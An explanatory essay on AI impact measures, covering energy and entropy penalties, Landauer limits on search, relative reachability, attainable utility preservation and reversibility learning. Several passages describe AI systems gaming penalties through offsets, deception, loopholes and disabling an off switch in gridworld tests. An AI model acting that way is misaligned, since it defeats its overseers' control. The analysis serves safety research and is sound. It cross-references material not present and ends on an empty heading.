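A reactor has to exceed almost any energy limit to do its job, but most tasks need far less energy than a reactor produces. For those tasks, a designer could limit the energy an agent uses. One proposal on the forum LessWrong would penalize an agent for the energy it uses or the entropy it creates, and another would set a hard limit on the rate of entropy production.

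### Filling a cauldron

The penalty was a response to Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford University. *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of the talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Yudkowsky described a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. An enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia* has much the same goal, and it keeps pouring in water until the cauldron overflows. This happens partly because the utility leaves out nearly everything people care about, such as a dry floor. The utility also puts no limit on effort, because more effort can always make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

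Yudkowsky then subtracted an impact term from the utility and asked how to calculate it. One candidate is a distance penalty much like Arbital's sum of atomic movements, and it fails in the same way because of chaos. The penalty also rewards offsetting, so an AI that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics the same. It also rewards deception, since the AI could make everything within reach look as if it had not acted.

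A reader who posts as akeshet asked whether a more physical penalty would do better, one that counts the additional energy consumed or entropy created because of the agent's actions. akeshet thought these penalties would not have quite the same weaknesses, and that they should be more robust because highly destructive acts typically use a lot of energy. In the general form U = u − μR, R would be the extra energy in joules or the extra entropy in joules per kelvin.

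An energy penalty does help with the flooding. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the thread. Raising 100 litres of water by one metre takes about 1,000 joules, and a robot that turns a fifth of its electricity into lifting uses about 5,000. Suppose that after filling the cauldron the robot is 99% sure it is full, and that each extra 10-litre bucket, at 500 joules, halves the remaining doubt. If μ is 10⁻⁶ per joule, the penalty for each bucket is 0.0005 units of utility. The robot pours four extra buckets, which gain it 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and about 0.0006 units, then stops. If μ is 20 times larger, the penalty per bucket is 0.01, and the robot stops as soon as the cauldron is full.

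The penalty also closes the loophole that chaos creates in the distance measure. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that builds things out of the carbon dioxide in the air. Splitting all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere into carbon and oxygen would take at least 3 × 10²² joules, about 50 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year. An energy penalty applies to that energy use regardless of where the molecules would otherwise have gone.

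### Energy spent and entropy created

akeshet offered energy and entropy as alternatives, but the two penalties would lead to different behaviour. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set out the difference while defining measures of energy efficiency for AI systems:

energy consumed = heat released + change in internal energy + work delivered outside + energy stored for later

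Heat is the one of these four terms that accounts for the entropy released into the surroundings. Suppose a robot draws a billion joules from the grid and stores 90% of it in batteries. An energy penalty counts the whole billion, but an entropy penalty counts only the 100 million joules lost as heat, or about 340,000 joules per kelvin. The entropy penalty therefore does little to discourage an agent from stockpiling energy, which a destructive plan might well require. It also does little to discourage converting carbon dioxide, because an ideal process would store nearly all the energy in the carbon and oxygen.

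If the energy penalty counts only energy the robot consumes, it misses water released from a rooftop tank or from behind the sluice gate. akeshet's wording suggests a broader count. An entropy penalty covers the falling water without an extra rule, because the water's energy turns into heat when it lands.

### Turning off the stars

Another reader replied with two objections. The first, presented as partly a joke, was that an entropy penalty heavy enough to stop the AI from doing bad things would also stop it from doing anything except rushing to turn off the stars. The Sun produces about 7 × 10²² joules per kelvin of entropy every second (its power output divided by its surface temperature). Filling the cauldron produces about 14 joules per kelvin, from the 4,000 joules the robot wastes as heat. If μ is set so that the penalty for filling the cauldron is 0.01 units, putting out the Sun one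 second sooner would gain the AI about 5 × 10¹⁹ units, compared with 1 unit for a full cauldron.

A household robot can't reach the Sun, but it has the same incentive with things it can reach. The 2,000-watt heater described earlier produces as much entropy in two seconds as filling the cauldron does. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which produces entropy at a third of a watt per kelvin, so the robot would also prefer the room to contain nobody alive. Yudkowsky's remark about the cancer patient applies literally here. Over 30 years, a cured patient's body would produce about 300 million joules per kelvin of entropy, although some of that would have been produced anyway when the patient's food rotted or fed someone else.

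The obvious fix is to charge only for entropy beyond what would have been produced anyway, with no credit for producing less:

R = max(0, S(action) − S(nothing))

Here S is the total entropy produced in each case. The AI no longer gains anything from turning off a star for its own sake, but it can still offset the entropy it produces by reducing entropy production elsewhere. For example, the robot can bring its penalty for filling the cauldron back to zero by switching off somebody's heater for two seconds.

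### What counts as doing nothing

The fix depends on working out what would happen if the AI did nothing, which the reply treated as an unsolved problem. An AI is a program, and a deterministic program with fixed inputs has only one possible output. If that output is "fill the cauldron", then asking what would follow if the same program had returned "do nothing" is like asking what would follow if 7 were not a prime number. These questions are called logical counterfactuals. The reply suggested that any solution seems to involve subjective choices that match the ones humans make.

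Armstrong's wire, on which a random event occasionally erases the AI's message, avoids the logical puzzle because the message really might not arrive. But a designer still has to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the cauldron robot draws 100 watts while it stands idle. If the baseline is a switched-off robot, an hour of idling adds about 1,200 joules per kelvin of entropy, nearly 90 times as much as filling the cauldron, but it adds none if the baseline is an idle robot. Takahashi and Hayashi faced the same choice in measuring how efficiently an agent controls its surroundings. They recommended that researchers define the do-nothing policy and report its energy separately, because otherwise the results are ambiguous.

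The designer of a workshop robot can simply pick a convention, but the choice is harder when the agent has already started something, as with the half-finished power station.

### Entropy that would have been produced anyway

Many policies completely rearrange the world without adding much entropy, which the reply called a fatal objection. Some of them take advantage of the entropy that nature constantly produces, which allows "entropy offsets".

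An example with sunlight, not taken from the thread, shows how this could work. Suppose a square kilometre of desert absorbs 200 megawatts on average and turns it all into heat, producing entropy at a rate of more than 600,000 watts per kelvin. An AI covers the sand with solar panels that absorb the same amount of light and convert a fifth of it into electricity. The resulting 40 megawatts run a factory on the site, which the AI could use to make ploughs or weapons. That energy ends up as heat, as it would have in the sand, so the factory adds nothing to the total entropy production. The total is lower than before while the factory's products store some of the energy.

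The reply also considered a possible patch, which is to separate what is the AI's fault from what is not. As a first attempt, anything that would have happened under the null action is not the AI's fault. The designer could then penalize the AI for all the entropy the factory produces, about 130,000 watts per kelvin, without subtracting the entropy that heating the sand would have produced.

This patch works for the factory but fails for a river. Water that drops ten metres produces the same entropy whichever channel it takes. An AI could dig a short trench that diverts the river into a town, and because the water would have fallen anyway, the patch would count only the entropy from digging against the AI.

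According to the reply, further patches would probably also fail, because the AI would still be searching for weaknesses its designers had forgotten to fix. This is a strong argument against relying on patches when the AI is better than its designers at finding loopholes. It matters less for a workshop robot that can do only a few dozen things, since the designers could test the penalty on each of them.

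### Two identical strawberries

Stephen Fowler's proposal is meant for more capable systems. In the abstract for the Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how to get an "arbitrarily smart and powerful agent" to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. Fowler's post, *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, starts from a harder version, in which an AI has to make two strawberries identical at the cellular level without causing anything weird or disruptive. The strawberries would be harmless, but an AI able to make them could probably do a great deal else. Fowler thought it exceptionally hard to write a finite list of prohibitions that would withstand a superintelligence looking for the best way to do the task.

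He proposed that the predicted entropy production per second in the local region should stay within some δ of what it would be if the AI did not act at all. He did not give a formula, but the rule can be written as

|E[σ(t) | π] − E[σ(t) | π₀]| ≤ δ for every time t from 0 to T

Here σ(t) is the rate at which the region produces entropy, in watts per kelvin, π is the AI's plan, and π₀ is the policy of not acting. E is the AI's expectation, δ is the permitted difference, and T is how long the limit lasts. Fowler did not specify the size of the region, δ or T.

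The limit applies to decreases as well as increases, so it also forbids turning off a star. Suppose the task requires a laboratory that draws 10 kilowatts, which at 300 kelvin produces entropy at a rate of 33 watts per kelvin. If δ is 40 watts per kelvin, the laboratory can run, but a 100-megawatt factory can't, because it produces about 330,000 watts per kelvin, more than 8,000 times the limit. Fowler held that the limit would automatically exclude almost all unexpected strategies that involve high levels of optimisation.

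The word "local" weakens this limit considerably, because an AI could rent computers or a factory on another continent and the entropy they produce would not count. A larger region would include them but wouldn't deal with offsets. About 250 square metres of solar panels could power the laboratory without adding to the region's total, and larger arrays could power larger projects.

### Approximate forecasts

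A commenter on Fowler's proposal objected that there are a billion reasonable-seeming impact measures, and that the main challenge for any that uses a counterfactual is how to handle chaos. The commenter wanted to abandon counterfactuals and have the AI learn the "causal backbone" of the world instead, possibly using entropy production to quantify it. Fowler doubted that this would describe the world well, partly because the physical basis of causality is itself difficult.

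On chaos, he answered that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate approximation of the no-action case. He conceded that one could construct environments where the calculation goes badly wrong and the AI behaves arbitrarily badly, but said that this is true of every proposal for safe AI.

Fowler's answer works for the weather if the AI compares forecasts instead of outcomes, as with the sneeze and the hurricane. But clouds would still make it hard for an inspector to check the AI's effect afterwards. A thick cloud at noon can lower the entropy production of a square kilometre by more than a million watts per kelvin, several times what the factory produces. Fowler called the change in entropy production potentially measurable, but instruments can measure only the region's actual production. What it would have produced without the AI's action still has to be predicted. The inspector would learn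 more by metering the laboratory's electricity use.

Ordinary forecasting errors also matter, because an AI that compares many plans may choose one whose entropy production it has underestimated. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 10 watts per kelvin. Among a million plans, the worst underestimate is typically about 49 watts per kelvin, so a plan that appears to meet a limit of 40 could produce almost 90. That is still tiny compared with the factory's entropy production. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much entropy the AI would have to produce to cause a catastrophe.

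### Does a catastrophe need more entropy than useful work?

Fowler conjectured that the entropy "budget" an agent needs for economically useful tasks is well below the amount needed to cause an existential disaster. If so, a designer could set δ somewhere in the gap:

σ(useful work) < δ < σ(disaster)

The conjecture works well for explosions. The energy of a 100-kiloton warhead produces about 1.4 × 10¹² joules per kelvin of entropy once it has turned into heat. The factory takes seven weeks to produce that much, but the warhead does so almost at once, so a limit on the rate of entropy production can allow the factory and forbid the warhead. A limit on the yearly total would have the same weakness as in the reactor example, because a limit high enough for the factory would also allow seven warheads.

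Limits on energy use or entropy can miss harms that work through people and other living things. The body of each person who ordered the worst massacres of the twentieth century produced about a million times less entropy than the factory. An AI might need only a few kilowatts of computing power to deceive people or give them orders. Starting an epidemic takes little energy, because the germs multiply using the energy of the people they infect.

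If a million people died, the entropy production of human bodies would fall by about 330,000 watts per kelvin, almost exactly what the factory adds. A limit loose enough for the factory would also allow the deaths, and an AI that caused both would score close to zero. Even with δ at 40, the limit would allow about 120 deaths.

Fowler was writing about existential disasters, though, and these are easier to detect if the region is the whole Earth. If everyone died, other creatures would consume most of the food, but the coal, oil and gas that people burn would stay in the ground. The Earth's entropy production would then fall by roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ watts per kelvin, far outside any sensible limit. The rule would catch an extinction that the AI foresaw happening within the time T. But this fall is a consequence of the disaster, whereas Fowler's conjecture is about the budget an agent needs to cause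 one, which could be very small.

With better technology, an agent could do more within any fixed budget. Takahashi and Hayashi use the example of an agent that tidies a room. Each bit of order it imposes takes at least about kT ln 2 of work, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, and real motors use far more. Suppose a strawberry has 20 million cells and each takes 1,000 bits to describe. Arranging them all would then take at least 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, while a 10-kilowatt laboratory uses 864 million joules a day. An AI that closed even a small part of this gap could do far more under the same δ, whether useful or harmful.

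Measuring information instead of heat might help. *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* defines cognitive work as directed changes in the information content of the world that are unlikely to happen by chance. A commenter on the essay suggested that an existential threat may need much more of this work than useful tasks do. This is Fowler's conjecture with heat replaced by information, and it could in principle account for a lethal order that uses almost no energy.

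Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep track of cognitive work, because algorithms can be copied and passwords can unlock optimisation. A random 20-character password contains about 130 bits regardless of what it protects. Someone replied that information theory supplies the necessary laws and that it might be possible to infer the work done from other quantities, as physicists infer work from heat and internal energy, but did not offer a method.

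### Heat as a limit on search

Fowler also suggested monitoring the entropy that an AI produces while it searches for a plan. The minimum heat for erasing a bit, kT ln 2, which came up with the pack of cards, is known as Landauer's limit. A search normally erases a lot of bits, because the computer overwrites its working for one candidate when it moves on to the next. If each candidate involves erasing at least b bits, the number of candidates is limited to

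N ≤ Q / (b kT ln 2)

where Q is the heat released and T is now the temperature. One joule of heat at 300 kelvin allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. If b is 1,000, the AI can have considered no more than 3.5 × 10¹⁷ candidates.

An AI that examines fewer plans is less likely to come across an extreme one, so Fowler took this as a limit on optimisation pressure too. The limit seemed to him to hold whatever technology the search used, and he noted that it is many orders of magnitude above the efficiency of today's computers.

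A rough calculation shows how far above Landauer's limit an AI chip operates. Suppose the chip draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and each operation has to erase 100 bits. Landauer's limit would allow 3.5 × 10²¹ operations a second for the same heat. An inspector who knew only how much heat the chip released could therefore conclude only that the search was no larger than about 1.7 million such chips could perform in the same time.

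Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, expresses the difference as an overhead factor F:

E = F × N × kT ln 2

In this formula, E is the energy a computation uses and N is the smallest number of irreversible bit operations it needs. F is far greater than 1 in practice. It is higher for ordinary processors than for graphics chips, which use less energy moving data. Perrier expects it to be lower still for neuromorphic chips, which update only the artificial neurons that are active. An AI that moved to hardware with a thousandth of the overhead could search a thousand times as much while producing the same heat.

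An inspector who knows the chips can use their actual overhead and get a much tighter limit. This limit depends on the technology, so an AI that designs its own chips could make it obsolete.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to what a search achieves. Perrier assumes that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs, but acknowledges it is unclear how generally this approach applies. Finding a name in a list of a million can take a million steps if the names are checked one by one, but only about 20 if the list is sorted and the search repeatedly halves it. An AI given a finished plan doesn't need to search at all.

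### Computing without erasing

Even the minimum of kT ln 2 per bit has exceptions. Takahashi and Hayashi argue that it is a sound benchmark only for computers that reuse their memory, and only if the total includes the energy needed to prepare that memory. In their proof, a computer starts with a block of memory filled with zeros and flips each zero for which the corresponding bit in the data is a one, which produces a perfect copy of the data. Repeating the operation would restore the zeros, so no information has been lost, and in principle the heat released can be arbitrarily small. That heat doesn't include the energy used to prepare the blank memory elsewhere.

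In practice, blank memory on its own avoids very little heat. A petabyte of it (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) avoids at least 23 millionths of a joule, which the 1,000-watt chip releases in 23 billionths of a second.

Reversible computing is a more serious problem for Fowler's limit. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can run a calculation, copy the answer, and then reverse the calculation to restore its memory without erasing anything. A search that did this for every candidate and kept only the best one might examine 2⁶⁰ candidates, about a billion billion, and have to erase only the 60 bits or so that identify the winner. This is consistent with the inequality that Takahashi and Hayashi use, which limits how much information a system learns from its data for a given amount of heat, not how many steps it takes.

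A computer can approach zero heat only by running ever more slowly, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting speed along with energy. Today's AI systems do not run reversibly, and Takahashi and Hayashi put the energy used in training them many orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. Fowler's limit therefore holds for existing chips, with an enormous margin, but it depends on the technology. For now, an inspector could restrict a search more effectively by limiting the power supply and checking which chips are attached to it. A 10-kilowatt supply can run no more than ten of the 1,000-watt chips.

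## A vase in the robot's path

A limit on energy or entropy works best against plans that involve a lot of either, but most household accidents involve very little. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a vase stands in the path of a robot moving a box. A good impact measure should make the robot go around the vase, even if its instructions don't mention it.

### Ten joules against two hundred

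Suppose the vase weighs 1 kilogram and stands on a narrow table 1 metre high. If the robot pushes straight through, the vase falls and releases about 10 joules. Going round the table takes two seconds longer, and a 100-watt robot uses 200 joules in that time. (These figures are illustrative.)

A penalty on the energy the robot uses therefore favours breaking the vase. Gravity supplies the energy of the fall, so the robot isn't penalised for it. Even if the designer counts that energy, the penalty is 10μ for breaking the vase and 200μ for the detour, where μ is the weight of the penalty. The detour has the larger penalty at every positive μ, and raising μ widens the gap. An entropy penalty also favours breaking the vase, since the fall produces about 0.03 joules per kelvin and the detour about 0.7. A hard limit of one million joules allows both, so the robot takes the faster route, through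 the vase.

The designer could exempt the robot's own battery from the penalty. The detour then scores zero and the vase's fall scores 10 joules, so the robot goes around the vase. But dropping a 1-kilogram cushion from the same height also scores 10 joules, so the penalty gives the robot no more reason to avoid breaking the vase than to avoid dropping the cushion.

The damage also leaves little physical trace. Cracking porcelain takes roughly 10 to 20 joules per square metre of crack, so breaking a vase along a tenth of a square metre takes one or two joules. The rest of the impact energy becomes heat and sound, and the pieces together weigh as much as the vase did.

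The energy in an event therefore doesn't determine the loss it causes. The detour uses 20 times the energy of the fall and harms nobody. The cushion and the vase release equal energy when they fall, but only the vase is ruined. The owner loses an arrangement of the porcelain that holds water and flowers. The main alternatives to physical measures try to capture this loss by measuring what remains possible afterwards.

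### Relative reachability

Relative reachability penalises making states of the world harder to reach than under the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the maximum runs over all the ways it could behave, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

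d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state y in the set S.

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places, the vase is either whole or broken, and the robot cannot mend it. That makes 20 states. If the robot does nothing or goes around the vase, it can still reach all 20. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. If saving two seconds is worth 0.1 units of reward, the robot goes around the vase whenever μ is above 0.2, whereas no value of μ made it do so when the penalty was on energy.

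Discounting makes the measure depend on how long a repair would take. If γ is 0.99 and the robot could glue the vase together in 100 steps, ignoring walking time, breaking the vase lowers the reachability of each whole-vase state from 1 to about 0.37 instead of to zero. The penalty is then about 0.32.

Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to replace a simpler measure, which counts only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. The simpler penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the next 99. Relative reachability does penalize each further break, but by a shrinking amount. With many vases in the room, breaking k of them leaves a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all states within reach, so the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. (This calculation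 is not in the paper.) Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which could correct the imbalance.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract the average change in how well the agent could achieve a set of n auxiliary goals. The agent's reward becomes

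r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − (μ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The task reward is r, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The comparison with ∅ uses a stepwise inaction baseline.

In this example, the robot has three auxiliary goals and the values are made up:

| Auxiliary goal | Doing nothing | Breaking the vase | One step of the detour |
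|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in the vase | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Reaching the charger | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Making a mosaic from porcelain | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

If the detour takes four such steps, its penalty is 0.04μ, compared with 0.33μ for breaking the vase. If two seconds are again worth 0.1 units, the robot takes the detour when μ is above about 0.34. Breaking the vase also makes the mosaic easier to make, and AUP counts that gain as impact too.

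The example depends on including the goal that involves the flowers. Without it, the average change from breaking the vase is 0.05, barely more than the detour's 0.04, and the robot breaks the vase unless μ is above 10. Armstrong's objection about the bucket applies here too, because a set of goals may not include one that depends on the object.

Turner arrived at AUP by asking what makes an impact bad, and answered that a bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals. Impact in general is then any increase or decrease in the ability to achieve any goal. On this view, the positions of particles matter only if they affect what somebody can do. Because human goals are hard to write down, Turner used the agent's ability to achieve many goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. He also argued that an agent can't become more able to achieve its own goal without changing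 its ability to achieve some other goal, so it can't avoid the penalty altogether.

In Turner's example, making one paperclip is low impact because the agent can still do many other things with its remaining energy. Turning the planet into paperclips is high impact because undoing it would take a long time and nobody would get the free energy back.

Physical measures do capture something important, because free energy is useful for almost any goal, and using up a great deal of it reduces what anyone can do later. AUP and an energy limit should therefore give similar results for turning the planet into paperclips, but they may differ on small acts. A robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery spends less than 0.01% of its charge on the detour, which hardly changes what it can do later. The steel in a one-gram paperclip takes roughly 20,000 joules to produce, so an energy penalty would rate one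 paperclip as equal to 2,000 falling vases.

The robot's options can be a poor stand-in for the household's when the two differ. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options. It instead gives a limit on harm to the recipient of the agent's care priority over the agent's objective. Suppose a robot locks the vase in a cupboard and keeps the key. The owner can no longer put flowers in the vase, but the robot can do so almost as easily as before, so its penalty is small.

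### Boxes, sushi and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They graded behaviour from 0 (the unwanted shortcut) to 1 (the best behaviour) on a scale hidden from the agent.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so the older measure, difficulty of return, gave both the same penalty, and agents using it scored 0. Agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure scored close to 1.

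The other tests showed how much an agent's behavior depends on the baseline. When a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi away. In another test, a belt was carrying a vase to its destruction, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. An agent with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline removed the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline prevented the agent from putting it back.

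In another test, the agent could disable its off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains did not. This supports Turner's decision to count gains, although Krakovna and colleagues noted that doing so can also hinder changes that people want.

These results are a proof of concept. The researchers gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They also chose the weight of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score, which the designer of a real robot could not see.

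In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the vase on the shortest path. They gave the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and showed that in a deterministic world this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Without the extra reward, the agent broke the vase in every episode. It never broke the vase when the reward was calculated exactly, and broke it in about 12% of episodes when a neural network approximated the reward. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but the approximation reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

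The memory problem arises because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A room with only 20 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a million states.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner and his colleagues moved to a larger test called SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The SafeLife agent earns reward for adding grey cells or removing red ones. The green patterns nearby, which play the part of the vase, don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with how those cells would have developed without the agent.

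AUP used a single auxiliary goal here, which a neural network generated from pictures of 100,000 steps of random play. Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. This penalty is the closest thing in these experiments to a measure of physical change, although it counts changed cells and doesn't measure energy.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | Agent penalised for changed cells |
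|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, few green patterns | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Adding cells while others appear at random | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, the world stays still unless the agent acts, so counting changed cells is almost the same as counting side effects. In the fourth, yellow cells keep appearing on their own, and the agent is penalized for them too. The agent penalized for changed cells wandered erratically, while the AUP agent earned 11% more reward than an agent with no penalty. This was partly because the changed-cell penalty compares the world with its starting state. Comparing it with what would have happened without the agent's actions might have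 worked better, though the chaos of the game would have made that comparison difficult.

AUP was sensitive to its settings. Raising the final weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward in the easiest task from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. With eight auxiliary goals instead of one, the reward fell to 0.2. This surprised the researchers, because additional goals had reduced side effects in their earlier gridworlds without hurting performance on the task.

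### Learning which changes run one way

Another group of experiments looks for irreversible events without choosing any goals. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, took their inspiration from people's innate sense of the direction of time, which makes them careful with a vase because they know they cannot undo a break. Physicists call this direction the arrow of time and trace it to the second law of thermodynamics. They trained a neural network to find a function h of the state that tends to increase as time passes, with an extra term to stop it growing without limit. The penalty for a step from s to s′ is then proportional to

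max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

The function h was learned from random moves in a 7-by-7 world containing vases. It stayed level while the agent moved around and rose sharply whenever the agent broke a vase. Each rise was about the same size, so breaking 100 vases would count roughly 100 times as much as breaking one. In a separate test with particles on random walks, h largely agreed with the system's free energy, apart from sign and scale.

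The method needs an environment in which some changes tend not to reverse. For a simulated car rolling over hills without friction, h was almost constant and therefore uninformative. h can also track irrelevant changes. When the researchers added a clock to the state, h rose steadily with it, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. The training data matters too, because recordings of someone who repairs pottery would teach the network that whole vases come after broken ones.

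*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a related method from Google Research. A network receives two events in random order and predicts which came first. A glass on a table always comes before the same glass in pieces on the floor, so the order is certain and the change counts as irreversible. A rubber ball drops and bounces back, so either position is equally likely to come first. If the glass and the ball weigh the same and fall from the same height, they hit the floor with equal energy, so measuring energy would not distinguish the two falls, but predicting the order of events would.

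The designer can use these predictions to penalize irreversible actions by a fixed amount, or to reject them and make the agent choose again. In a test where a cart has to balance a pole, even an agent that moved at random reached the maximum of 50,000 steps when a well-chosen filter rejected its irreversible actions. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps.

An agent with the milder penalty solved nearly all of 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Ferret estimated that about half of the levels require at least one irreversible move, so the penalty did not stop the agent from making such moves when they were necessary.

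Neither method measures how much people mind a change. Opening a letter counts as irreversible, just as breaking the vase does, because a sealed envelope always comes before an opened one.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research keeps the form of these penalties but changes what they measure. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates how reversible each action is, as a number Φ, and subtracts μ(1 − Φ) from the reward. It also adds a rollback that makes the agent turn back after a poor step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has an agent imagine the consequences of an action and compare them with doing nothing at that step. It penalises only effects the agent judges negative, so it relies on the agent's values, something Hobson wanted to avoid.

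*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) later showed a serious weakness in learning about reversibility by trial and error. It tested a range of learning agents, including the rollback method, in simulated worlds with traps. As the traps became harder to escape, every method designed for safety or for learning without resets got stuck more often. Agents that the researchers returned to the start after each attempt kept learning. A household robot faces the same problem because it may have to break a vase to learn that vases break, and nobody can reset the room.

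*RLVP* (2026) penalises particular actions that a program can recognise, rather than measuring side effects in general, and still rewards the agent for the result. Compared with training on results alone, this cut destructive actions to a sixth and increased the amount of useful work the agent did. For the vase, such a rule might forbid touching anything on the table. It would work well, but someone would have to anticipate the risk to objects on the table, and impact measures were meant to remove that need.

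AUP has also been used outside small simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the AUP penalty to agents built on language models, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers.

The most ambitious use is in a theory of corrigibility, which means that an AI stays open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives in strict order: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. For the fourth, he adapts AUP to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world:

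B = (1/k) Σᵢ |E[uᵢ | nothing] − E[uᵢ | action]|

Each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and the expectations use the assistant's beliefs about the hidden state. Suppose a robot in a dark room believes there is a 20% chance that a vase is in its path. One of four utilities is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, and the other three don't change. Driving straight ahead then has an impact of 0.2/4, or 0.05. Like the energy rule as written earlier, this measure compares forecasts, so the robot's score depends on its beliefs.

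Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain from the task can outweigh the low-impact objective. He proves that the best policy for such an assistant in a one-round game is to wait for human approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. He also bounds how often an assistant would fail if it learned its objectives imperfectly. Both results are theorems about an idealised game.

The proofs do not require any particular auxiliary utilities. Those Nayebi specifies concern the off switch and the assistant's own values, so nothing protects the vase unless a designer adds a utility for it. Adding a utility for eggs would bring back the omelette problem, because no task reward could then justify breaking an egg.

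### Can sensors do better?

Defenders of physical measures can reply that an instrument can measure energy in joules without anyone choosing a set of goals. An automatically generated goal reduced side effects in all four SafeLife tasks, which makes the need to choose goals less of a burden for AUP. The effect of a given goal is still unpredictable, though. When Turner and colleagues replaced the generated goal with a random function of the picture, it achieved little in three tasks but removed 48% of the side effects in the fourth. Energy penalties also require choices, and in the vase example, exempting the robot's battery reversed the result.

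The argument about instruments is stronger. An inspector who distrusts the robot can attach a meter and confirm that the detour used 200 joules. No meter can measure how well the robot could have put flowers in the vase, because that number is an estimate made by the robot's own software. If the estimate is wrong, the penalty will be too. This is a good reason to prefer joules for capping a robot's power supply.

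The meter would detect little if the vase broke. The fall releases as much energy as the robot uses in a tenth of a second of driving, and scales under the floor would show the same weight before and after. A microphone would pick up the crash, but only someone who already wanted to protect the vase would program it to listen for that sound.

The function h that Rahaman and colleagues learned is the best evidence that a measure akin to free energy can protect a vase without any list of goals. But h responded to broken vases partly because their simulation left out most of the physics. It described the world as squares that do or do not contain a vase, and omitted heat, wear and the battery. A draining battery would probably have raised h at every step, as their clock did.

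A defender could instead count the energy needed to restore what was there. Firing a new 1-kilogram vase in a kiln takes several million joules, more than 10,000 times the energy of the detour, while picking up the cushion takes about ten joules. Under this measure, the robot would go round the vase but could drop cushions. This works for anything a factory can replace, but it fails for an antique, because a new vase can't replace it, just as a refill couldn't replace the widow's bathwater.

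In the examples above, relative reachability and AUP also give the antique the same penalty as a jam jar in the same place, unless someone adds weights or goals that distinguish the two. They do at least protect both objects. This delays the robot by two seconds in this room, but it could stop the robot in a recycling centre, where its task is to crush thousands of jars.

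## A computer command: large effects from little energy

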